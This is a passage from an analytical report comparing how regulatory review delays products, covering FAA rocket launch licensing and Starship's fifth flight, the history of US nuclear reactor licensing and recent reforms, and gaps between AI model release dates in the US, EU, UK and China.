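A company needs a licence to launch a rocket, but the rocket doesn't need a type certificate. The FAA checks mainly that the launch won't endanger the public, property or national security, and the company doesn't have to show that the rocket will reach orbit. Since March 2021 the FAA has issued new licences under rules called Part 450, which let one licence cover many launches and let companies propose their own methods of showing that the risk is acceptable. This flexibility adds time to the review, since the FAA has to evaluate each new method.

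US law gives the FAA 180 days to decide on a licence application once it has accepted the application as complete. That period excludes the consultations companies must hold with the FAA before applying, and the regulations pause the count when the FAA is missing information it needs. If the consultations take 200 days and the FAA then works for 120 days, waits 60 for missing information and finishes 40 days after receiving it, the company gets its licence 420 days after the first meeting. Only 160 of those days count toward the 180-day limit.

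### Starship's fifth flight

SpaceX's dispute with the FAA in 2024 is unusually well documented. In June of that year, the FAA licensed the fourth test flight from Texas of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. For the fifth, SpaceX wanted to bring the booster back to the launch site and catch it with two mechanical arms on the tower.

On 10 September SpaceX complained publicly that the vehicle had been ready since the first week of August. The company had expected a licence in mid-September, but the FAA was now estimating late November. SpaceX blamed "superfluous environmental analysis" rather than any new safety concern. The analysis included the noise of the returning booster and where a discarded ring would fall into the sea. SpaceX also objected that new questions could repeatedly restart a 60-day consultation with the wildlife agencies.

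The FAA replied that the existing licence already allowed more flights with the same vehicle configuration and mission profile. SpaceX had chosen to change both, which triggered a deeper review. In mid-August, SpaceX also submitted new information showing that the flight would affect a larger area than the FAA had examined, so the FAA had to consult other agencies. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, later told a House committee that the sonic boom was a safety matter and that the delay was necessary.

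The FAA approved the flight on 12 October, about six weeks before its own estimate, and Starship flew the next morning. If SpaceX was ready when it said it was, the review delayed the flight by roughly nine or ten weeks. The FAA did not yet have the mid-August information during the first week or so of that period. The launch within a day of approval supports SpaceX's claim that it had been waiting, though the company may have used the extra weeks to test the tower and the software.

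Most of the disagreement is about which flight to compare with the real one. SpaceX could have attempted the catch earlier if no review had been required, but it could also have repeated its previous mission under the old licence without a new review. The FAA was right that SpaceX's choice to change the mission caused the review, though the review then caused the wait, as SpaceX said. Whether the analysis was worth two months depends on how likely it was to find something. The review finished in mid-October instead of late November, as first estimated, which suggests that the estimate allowed more time than necessary or that public pressure gave the work higher priority.

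The FAA approved the mission profile for Starship's sixth flight together with the fifth, because the requested changes fell within what it had already analysed. The sixth flight launched on 19 November, 37 days after the fifth, and SpaceX had the approval for that whole period. The FAA, the site and the rocket were the same, so the difference between the two flights is hard to attribute to a generally slow agency.

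A second agency had also held up an earlier flight. The FAA finished its safety review for Starship's second flight on 31 October 2023 but issued the licence only on 15 November, after the US Fish and Wildlife Service had finished a consultation that partly concerned a new water system for the launch pad. Doubling the FAA's safety staff would not have shortened those two weeks.

President Trump signed an executive order on 13 August 2025 that directed the transportation secretary to reconsider Part 450 and to speed up environmental reviews. In March 2026 the transition period for older licences ended, so companies that still held them had to move to Part 450. The effects of these two events on licensing times will be hard to separate. The move brought in rockets with long flight records, which should be easier to review, so the average licensing time could fall even if a company with an unfamiliar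 rocket waited as long as before.

### How much of a review a change restarts

Under aviation rules, the approval a changed design needs depends on how extensive the change is. A manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if the FAA would need to investigate almost the whole design again. For smaller changes, the manufacturer can amend an existing certificate, which is how Boeing obtained approval for the 737-10. The launch rules are similar in that the FAA can treat a new mission as covered by an earlier analysis.

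The delay a change causes depends on when it comes and how much of the finished work relied on the old design. Suppose a reviewer has 40 checks to do and completes one a day. After day 30 the developer changes a component, and eight of the finished checks depend on it. Repeating them moves the end of the review from day 40 to day 48. The same change after day 10 might affect only three finished checks and end the review on day 43. If nobody recorded which checks depend on which component, a cautious reviewer would repeat all 30 after the later change, and the review would end on day 70.

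Most of the possible delay in this example therefore comes from poor records. If the reviewer skips the repeat checks, as effectively happened with MCAS, the review finishes on time but covers an outdated design. Starting early is still worthwhile if the developer reports every change promptly and has agreed with the reviewer beforehand which checks each change reopens. Listing those checks is much harder for an AI model still in training, because a single round of training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

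## Nuclear reactors: review, changing requirements and construction

At Boeing and SpaceX, the late changes that reopened finished checks mostly came from the companies themselves. In the 1970s, by contrast, the American nuclear regulator often changed the requirements for reactors while companies were building them. A reactor also takes much longer to build than to license, so a rule can delay it by years even if the review is quick.

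### Two routes to a licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed American reactors since 1975, when it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the older of its two licensing routes, a utility needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating licence before it loads fuel. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how the permit process worked at the time. The utility submitted a preliminary safety report and an environmental report. NRC staff asked several hundred questions, in two rounds, and wrote their own safety evaluation, which an independent committee of nuclear experts reviewed. A licensing board then held public hearings and decided on the permit.

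At that point engineers had designed only 30 to 35% of the reactor. They designed the rest during construction, and the NRC approved it as they went. This let work start years earlier, but the utility began building without knowing everything the NRC would require.

The second route is a combined licence to build and operate, which Congress wrote into law in 1992, according to GAO. A reactor vendor can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility that uses the design then mainly has to show that it suits the site. This moves most of the questions to before construction. The builder must then follow the certified design or apply for an amendment.

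### Late reactors in the 1970s

Planning, licensing and building a reactor took 10 or 11 years in the late 1970s, up from six or seven a decade earlier. Permit reviews averaged 10 months for permits issued in 1967 and 35 months for those issued in 1972, partly because applications were waiting in a queue. During the 1960s the licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while the staff grew by half, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Then a court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required a full environmental analysis for every licence, which added about two years to the applications already under review.

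Ehrlich looked separately at delays before and after the permit. For 24 projects that received permits in the mid-1970s, the review ran an average of ten months past the NRC's 21-month target. Most of this delay came from substantive disagreements, such as whether the emergency cooling would work or whether the ground was stable enough.

The delays after the permit were longer and had different causes. In August 1977, 84 reactors under construction were on average 26 months behind the fuel-loading dates their owners had first announced, and most of them still had years of work left.

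| Cause of delay during construction | Months per reactor | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labour and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| NRC actions, including design changes it ordered | 2.1 | 8% |
| Courts, referendums and other public bodies | 2.9 | 11% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |

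The utilities' own explanations agree with this. Messing (1978), in *Reasons for Delay in Powerplant Licensing and Construction*, reproduced a survey of nuclear plants due to open in 1973. Of 261 plant-months of delay, the owners attributed 84 to poor labour productivity, 68 to late equipment and 23 (9%) to changes in regulation. Utilities had a strong incentive to blame the government, so their low figure for regulation is fairly credible.

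The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*, which argued for a bill to speed up licensing, put the whole process at 12 to 15 years and attributed most of that time to regulation. Permit review took about 30 months, roughly a quarter of the 10 or 11 years that Ehrlich reported. The Heritage Foundation's claim could be true only if it also counted construction work that the rules made necessary.

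Some reactors had a second cause of delay behind the first. The owner of the Catawba reactors in South Carolina postponed them because it was short of money. If it had not, the NRC's review of the emergency cooling would have delayed them. At Waterford in Louisiana, the NRC contended that the utility had let the safety review drag on because it was fighting an antitrust case that would have delayed the permit anyway. If so, this was pacing, but only the NRC's account is on record.

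A more serious weakness of Ehrlich's method is that he measured delay against the target date each utility announced when it got its permit. A utility would already have allowed for any requirement it knew about. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a statistical study from the 1980s, gives both planned and actual construction times. For reactors started in 1966 and 1967, utilities planned on 52 months and took 91. For those started in 1974 and 1975, they planned on 68 months and took about 132. Construction had become 41 months longer, but 16 of those months were already in the plan, so a study of missed target dates leaves them out. Larger reactors account for some of the 16 months, but new rules probably account for some too.

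### Rules that changed during construction

A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led the NRC to write much more detailed fire standards. In March 1979, the month Ehrlich's paper came out, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980 and tightened its requirements for plants already half built.

Beaver Valley, also in Pennsylvania, has one reactor licensed before the accident and one licensed after it. Unit 1 got its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence six years later, in July 1976. Unit 2 got its permit in May 1974 and its licence 13 years later, in August 1987. Weak demand and high interest rates delayed many reactors in those years, so the new rules can't explain the whole difference. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites research showing that reactors under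 construction at the time of the accident had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants, and attributes the increase to physical rework rather than interest.

A new rule can delay construction for much longer than the required work takes. If the NRC asks for a wider gap between two sets of cables, engineers have to redraw the room, and a crew has to take out cables it has already installed. Pipefitters due in the room next have to wait or go elsewhere. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites interviews indicating that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. Much of this was bad management, but repeated redesign makes each of these problems worse.

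The time lost to such redesign is requirement time, and the NRC's records don't count any of it as review time. Utilities might well have reported it in a survey as poor labour productivity, so the 9% they blamed on regulation in 1973 is probably too low.

Slow projects also face more new rules. Suppose a reactor would take 60 months to build under fixed rules, but one new rule arrives each year and adds three months of rework. The five rules from the first 60 months add 15 months, during which another rule arrives and adds more rework, so the reactor takes 80 months. If each rule adds six months, it takes 120. The Energy Information Administration described the same loop, and found that a 1% longer construction period was associated with costs about 1.2% higher, excluding interest and inflation.

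Changing requirements affect AI developers less than reactor builders, because AI projects are shorter. If requirements change once a year, they will change about ten times during a ten-year reactor project, while a model that takes four months to develop has about a one-in-three chance of facing a change.

### Dividing the overrun between causes

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the trouble was due to regulation, mostly by studying costs, because cost records are better than schedule records. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the rise in the cost of a standard reactor between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The reactor itself had hardly changed. The government database they used lists the causes as a mixture of new safety rules, owners' reactions to those rules, rework and low morale.

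They then looked closely at the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, and another 30% to research and development, mainly a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40% or so came from declining performance on site, which no rule had directly required.

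The effect of regulation could be higher or lower than 30%. The new shell was partly a safety measure, and the researchers had to judge what caused each fall in productivity. The containment building also made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with regulation having caused nearly all of the increase, or almost none of it.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two model reactors that enter service in 1987, a well-run one finished in 72 months and a typical one finished in 98. It attributes 40% of the 26-month difference to equipment suppliers, 28% to design and management, 19% to construction firms and 13%, or a little over three months, to the regulator. The regulator's share of the extra cost was higher, at 22%.

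These shares come from a model and depend heavily on its assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues assume that the regulator was to blame for all rework caused by starting with an unfinished design, although a utility could have chosen to finish the design first. This could overstate the regulator's share. The comparison could also understate it, because both reactors had to meet the rules of the 1980s. Like Ehrlich's comparison, it excludes the effect of any requirement that slowed the well-run project as much as the typical one.

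Management made a large difference under the same rules. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction had real costs about 35% lower than those that hired an outside manager. But the agency could not separate the effects of changing rules from those of poor management, and said doing so would require a detailed history of each reactor.

### Four recent projects

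NuScale, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small 50-megawatt reactor. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020, within its 42-month schedule. NuScale has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application. NRC staff spent about 115,000 hours on the first and heaviest of the review's six phases. Even if the whole review took twice that, NuScale worked more than eight hours for every hour the NRC did. Much of NuScale's work went into designing a reactor it wanted to sell anyway, so only part of it went into meeting the NRC's requirements, and nobody has published the split.

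NuScale's formal certification took until January 2023, but this didn't delay any reactor because no customer was ready to build one. Its first customer, a group of western utilities, cancelled its project that November after the expected price of the power rose sharply. By then NuScale was promoting a 77-megawatt version, which needed its own review. The NRC approved that version in May 2025, 22 months after accepting the application.

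Oklo, a California company, applied in March 2020 for a combined licence for a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents or about which parts were important for safety, but left it free to apply again. Oklo wasn't ready by the NRC's standard, but the NRC took 19 months to turn the application down after accepting it for review in June 2020. Oklo would have found out much sooner if the NRC had refused the application in the first few months.

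Oklo's later actions suggest that the NRC was not its only obstacle. In July 2025, three and a half years after the denial, Oklo was still having the NRC check a draft of part of its next application. Aurora had meanwhile grown to 75 megawatts, making it a different product from the one the NRC had denied.

Vogtle 3 and 4, two large reactors in Georgia, are the only reactors that American companies have both started and finished building under a combined licence. The owners applied in March 2008 and got the licence in February 2012. They had planned to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017, but unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024. The review took almost four years and construction took more than 11, although some site work went ahead before the licence under a separate permit.

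The review did delay Vogtle somewhat. Forsyth and colleagues mention an $800 million dispute between the owners and their contractors over late regulatory approvals. In 2012 inspectors found that steel bars for unit 3's foundation didn't match the certified design, and the builders needed a licence amendment before they could pour the concrete in March 2013. But most of the seven years of delay came later, while the owners already held their licence. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that crews at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed. A faster review would not have helped either project much, and Summer's owners abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

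TerraPower's plant in Wyoming is the clearest case of a delay unrelated to review. The plant needs more highly enriched uranium than ordinary reactors use, and Russia was the only commercial supplier. In December 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower announced that a lack of fuel would delay the plant's planned 2028 opening by at least two years. It did not apply for a construction permit until March 2024. The NRC planned a 27-month review but finished its safety evaluation in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application.

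Whether those nine months let the plant open sooner depends on whether building the reactor or obtaining the fuel takes longer from here. If the fuel comes last, the faster review has only created spare time in the construction schedule. If construction finishes last, the plant could open as much as nine months sooner, provided TerraPower was ready to start the nuclear part of the work as soon as it had permission. The plant still needs an operating licence.

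### The 18-month limit

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order enforces this deadline by capping the fees the NRC can charge for staff hours, and it allows pauses only when the applicant is at fault. It also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations.

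The 18-month limit has had little time to produce results. An application submitted the day after the order would reach 18 months in late November 2026. TerraPower's review is the best sign so far that the NRC can work at this speed, but it began a year before Trump signed the order. The NRC approved NuScale's larger reactor six days after the order, too soon for the order to have been the cause. Longstreth and colleagues see early signs that recent reforms are working, but those reforms include two earlier acts of Congress as well as the order.

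Even if the NRC always meets the limit, the effect on opening dates will be modest. If it had licensed Vogtle in 18 months instead of 47, and construction had still taken just as long, unit 3 would have opened 29 months sooner, which is about a sixth of the 15 years between application and operation. The limit may also move work into the period before the application. If the NRC can't stop the clock, it has good reason to turn away incomplete applications, as it did with Oklo's, or to insist on longer talks before a company applies.

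According to Pielke, the order also directed the NRC to set clearer limits on when it can require design changes during construction. Judging by the record of the 1970s and 1980s, this could save more time than the 18-month limit, because it would reduce rework as well as waiting.

The reform itself, however, keeps changing the rules. By July 2026 the NRC had more than 25 sets of new regulations under way because of the order. On 1 July it proposed another broad revision, which it called the most comprehensive in decades. It had finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors only in March, seven years after Congress asked for one. Longstreth and colleagues warn that reorganising an agency can slow it down, and they recommend narrow adjustments for the next few years. A company designing a reactor in 2026 can't be sure which rules will apply when it submits its application, even if most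 of the changes are meant to help it.

### Reactors authorised without the NRC

In 1979 Ehrlich described an option he called "full push", in which the Department of Energy would take over most licensing and finish in a year. The Trump administration has tried something similar on a small scale. Another order signed in May 2025 directed the department to authorise test reactors itself, without an NRC licence, and to aim for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from ten companies.

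Four reactors reached criticality by the 4 July deadline. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first, in early June at Idaho National Laboratory (Patteson, 2026, *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone to ramp up nuclear*). Valar Atomics' Ward 250 had followed by 18 June, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Deployable Energy's Unity was third, and World Nuclear News confirmed on 2 July that it had met the president's goal (*Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline*, 2026). The Department of Energy announced that Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X became the fourth early on Saturday 4 July.

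A little over a year from an executive order to a working chain reaction is very fast by nuclear standards. But at least three of the four were zero-power tests, in which the reactor produces almost no heat and no electricity. These tests create very little radioactive waste, so there is much less to review than for a power plant. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) calls what comes next the hard part. To sell power commercially, a company will still need an NRC licence, and Longstreth and colleagues note that neither the department's approval nor a successful run at one of its sites will be enough to get one. NRC staff may watch parts of the department's process to become familiar with a design, which could shorten their own review later, though no one yet knows by how much.

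Deployable Energy was not among the ten companies chosen in August 2025, so only three of the original 11 projects met the target date. What delayed the other eight is harder to establish. They all dealt with the same department, which had authorised other reactors in time, so general slowness there is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some had never planned to be ready so early. When the department selected Oklo's Aurora, the company was aiming to open it in late 2027 or early 2028. To explain the remaining delays, we would need to know when each company had its fuel, its finished reactor and its authorisation.

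The programme is good evidence that NRC licensing was holding back some small test reactors, since companies built several within months once they could avoid it. But the government also offered sites at a national laboratory and, in February 2026, exempted the pilot reactors from detailed environmental review, so we can't credit all the time saved to avoiding NRC licensing.

Fermi 1, an older reactor near Detroit, shows why speed isn't the only concern. The Atomic Energy Commission granted its construction permit in 1956, although the commission's own safety advisers had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Ten years later, a blockage in the cooling system caused two of the 103 fuel assemblies to melt. No radiation escaped. By later accounts, the blockage came from a loose metal plate that the designers had added late, at the safety advisers' urging.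 If so, the accident shows the risk of late design changes as much as the risk of hasty approval.

### Whether fear of review keeps applicants away

The industry's broader complaint is that regulation deters companies from proposing some reactors at all. Delay statistics leave these reactors out, just as drug approval records leave out drugs that companies abandon. *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on the New Nuclear* (2022), a study based partly on interviews with industry experts, argues that after Three Mile Island the rules became so changeable that only state-run utilities could risk a large reactor, because a private company might have to bet its existence on one. On this view, the possibility of a very long delay matters more than the average delay. Ehrlich's data partly support this, because most delays from public decisions were short but a few were very long. In one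 group of six young reactors, a state referendum had delayed one by 46 months and public decisions had not delayed the other five.

The cost of applying may also deter companies. The NRC charges applicants for its staff's time, and few start-ups can spend $500 million before they have a customer. Congress accepted this argument in 2024, and the NRC has since cut its hourly rate for advanced reactors to $148, less than half what it charges for other work.

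The main reply is that demand and cost explain the lack of new reactors better than regulation does. Cancellations exceeded new orders in 1975 and 1976, several years before Three Mile Island. Ehrlich asked financial analysts whether licensing scared off investors and concluded that the economy and state utility regulators' decisions mattered more. He also cited a New York study, which found that a utility's choice between coal and nuclear fuel did not affect the price of its securities. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the lack of new construction between 1977 and 2013 mainly to cheaper gas and memories of earlier construction delays. The association represents the industry, so it had no reason to play down the regulator's part. But changing rules caused some of those delays, so this explanation still leaves the NRC with some responsibility.

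The best test of whether review was holding up construction is what companies did once they had a licence. Utilities had applied to build 28 reactors by 2010, during a period when gas was expensive and Congress was offering loan guarantees. The NRC licensed 14. Companies started building four and finished two, and the other ten licences went unused as gas became cheap and electricity demand stopped growing. A shorter review would not have got those ten reactors built unless their owners could have committed to construction before the market changed.

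## The same AI model released on different dates in different countries

It is often hard to establish when a drug, aircraft or reactor was ready for release. With AI models it is sometimes easier, because developers release a model in one country before another. If Americans can use a model in March and Europeans can't until May, the model was ready in March, and something specific to Europe delayed it by two months. The cause could be a law, but it could also be a missing translation or a shortage of servers.

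### 375 releases by four companies

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the largest collection of gaps between countries' release dates. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, measured against the US release.

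Those shares come to about 41 releases in the EU and 27 in the UK, for the study's total of 68 cases, so a model that missed both markets seems to count twice. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as too little computing capacity, missing language support and products that weren't ready. Its summary gives no cause for the remaining three. Depending on what caused those, regulation was the main cause in 82% to 87% of cases.

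The 11% includes both short delays and models that were never released, so it can't be converted into an average delay in days. Britain never had to wait for the most capable model, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, and only for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The other three companies' combined EU rate must therefore have been below 11%.

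Delays also became less common. From January to May 2026, every model that the four companies released publicly in the US reached the EU and UK without delay. GovAI suggests that delays fell because the companies had built proper compliance departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The 2026 count excludes models such as Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind, which went only to selected organisations. GovAI thinks American national security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

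### Data protection law

GovAI found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Images, audio and live video caused more problems than text. The EU's law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

The GDPR doesn't generally require a regulator's approval before a chatbot launches. The developer needs a legal basis for using personal data and has to assess the risks itself. It must consult the regulator beforehand only if that assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce. Most of the delay that GovAI attributes to regulation therefore probably comes from meeting legal requirements, or from caution about later fines, rather than from waiting for a regulator's review.

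Most of the gap between release dates may come before a regulator gets involved, as it did with Google's Bard chatbot. Google opened Bard to American and British users on 21 March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU in mid-June. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in the EU, concluded that the company had not provided enough information about privacy. Google had announced the launch only a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns*. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, 114 days after its American launch but only about a month after the date Google had planned. Google could have sent the missing information in the spring, so even that month doesn't show that the regulator was slow.

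The EU and the UK have very similar data protection laws, so GovAI attributes the difference in release dates to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on what the law requires. Language may also explain the difference, since an American product needs no translation for Britain.

In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU the multimodal versions of its Llama models, which handle images as well as text. It still planned to release them in Britain, and it offered the EU a text-only version, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Companies download Llama and run it on their own computers, so a lack of European servers or a translated app can't explain the decision. The remaining explanations are European law or Meta's attitude towards it.

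### Caution or pressure

Many European policymakers believe that companies delay products to discredit the EU's rules, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The companies say they are being prudent.

Meta's high rate of delay could reflect either caution or a protest against European regulation. Meta had good reason for caution. It wanted to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts, and in June 2024, a month before its announcement about Llama, it paused plans to use Europeans' posts at the Irish regulator's request. But it could also protest without losing much revenue, because it gives Llama away. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose subscriptions every day they withheld a model from Europe.

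ITPro noted that Meta didn't say exactly what its concerns were. The law would be easier to believe as the obstacle if Meta had named a specific legal problem that a regulator could resolve. Meta left Europe out again when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. This looks more like a settled policy than a delay to finish paperwork, though the policy could still be a response to real legal risk.

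GovAI had to assign causes from public sources, and it calls its attributions tentative. Companies wrote many of the explanations for their own delays, and a company short of chips may prefer to blame a regulator. This probably inflates the share attributed to regulation. But even if GovAI was wrong about 21 of the 56 cases it attributed to regulation, regulation would still be the main cause in more than half of all 68 cases.

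People can also blame a delay on the wrong law. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode reached Britain before the EU in 2024, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the EU's AI Act as the rule cited for that delay. The Act's first prohibitions didn't apply until February 2025, months after Europeans got the voice mode, though OpenAI may have wanted to prepare for them. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any release in its dataset.

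Even when regulation is the main cause of a delay, removing the regulation may not eliminate the whole delay, because translation or other local work may take almost as long.

### The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. European developers could start building it into their own products that day through the programming interface (API), but European consumers couldn't use Anthropic's web app until 14 May.

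The simultaneous API release rules out several causes of the app's delay. Anthropic evidently considered the model safe enough for Europe and had the computing capacity to serve at least some customers there. An objection to the training data would have applied to both the API and the app, so it can't explain why only the app was late. The obstacle must have come from running a consumer service. Under the GDPR, Anthropic is mainly responsible for conversations in its own app, while the business that built the product is usually mainly responsible for conversations through the API. A consumer app also needs customer support, payment systems and terms that satisfy consumer law, so the cause may not have been data protection.

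Anthropic had also opened its web app in the United States and Britain in July 2023, about ten months before Europeans got it. The 71 days cover only the part of that wait after Claude 3 Opus was released. Every Claude model added to the app during those ten months was unavailable in the EU for the same reason.

One postponed product can therefore count as several delayed releases, so the 68 cases probably reflect fewer than 68 separate decisions. This may also explain some of the decline over time, because a company that has already opened its app in Europe can add the next model without the legal and commercial work of a first launch.

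### China's filing system

China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before they offer AI to the public. The requirement comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which covers ordinary public chatbots. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a formal review before release.

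In practice, China has two procedures, one for algorithms and one for large models, as *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) explains. The algorithm registration is mostly a formality, but the large-model filing is much harder, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in spring 2024.

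For the harder procedure, a company submits its own security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so the provincial cyberspace office can try the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and the officials test it again. The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator, which publishes a filing number once it is satisfied, according to the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. An app that only calls an already filed model through an API needs just a local registration.

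Scholars disagree about whether China's process is closer to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a specialist in Chinese law, reported lawyers' view that many companies only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, described it as closer to licensing because officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots.

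The lawyers expected officials to concentrate on the content of a model's answers. Time spent training a model to avoid politically unwelcome answers counts as requirement time if the company wouldn't otherwise have done that training, while time spent waiting for the next test counts as review time. No published records separate the two. A company also keeps revising and resubmitting without ever formally failing, and the government publishes only the successes.

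The best figures on duration come from Beijing, which has about 30% of the country's filed models, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). In February 2026, city officials said the average filing time had fallen from four months to two and credited one-on-one guidance for applicants, as gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported. The averages don't separate the time the regulator took from the time the company took, and the report doesn't specify when the count starts.

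### Whether published requirements sped up Chinese launches

Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher writing for Compliance Week, argues that detailed regulation made Chinese companies faster. In his account, the government publishes exactly what evidence it wants, engineers collect it while they train the model, and the company submits a complete application. He points out that Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, only 16 days after the rules took effect.

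Those 16 days aren't the length of a review. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March and let invited users try it, but the public had to wait more than five months after the presentation. Other companies opened chatbots on the same day as Baidu, which suggests that government approval set the date.

Hogue-Spears also cites as evidence the growth in filings, from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024 and 346 by April 2025. The 346 is a running total, but the 238 counts only new filings in 2024, which brought the total to 302, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Later totals from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and from Digital Policy Alert allow a consistent comparison.

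| Period | New filings | Average per month | Total at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| January to March 2025 | 44 | 15 | 346 |
| April to June 2025 | 93 | 31 | 439 |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 357 | 45 | 796 |

China completed more filings each month after it published a national standard for generative AI security in April 2025. But the number of completed filings doesn't show how long each one took. If a regulator completes 20 filings a month and has 80 in progress, the average filing takes four months. If it hires more staff and completes 40 a month with 160 in progress, the average is still four months. The growth in China could come entirely from more companies applying and more officials handling the applications.

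The timing of the earlier guidance also fits poorly with the claim. China issued its first detailed requirements for the assessments (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*) in early 2024. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed that spring still described the procedure as poorly formalised and constantly changing, and one said the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings.

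Beijing's shorter filing times better support the narrower claim that explaining a requirement can shorten a filing. If personal guidance really saved two months, many applicants must have been losing time because they didn't understand what officials wanted, even after the requirements were public. The shorter times don't show that companies launch sooner with the filing system than they would without one, and an average of two months is still a long time for a company that releases a new model every four months.

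Comparing a model's release dates in China and elsewhere could show how much delay China's approval system causes, but suitable cases are rare. The four American companies in GovAI's dataset don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they have no release dates there to compare. In November 2025, Mercedes-Benz became the first foreign company to have a large model approved in Beijing, with a voice assistant that relies on a Chinese company's model, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

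### The EU AI Act since August 2026

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, but a company may still delay a launch because it needs time to comply or fears a penalty.

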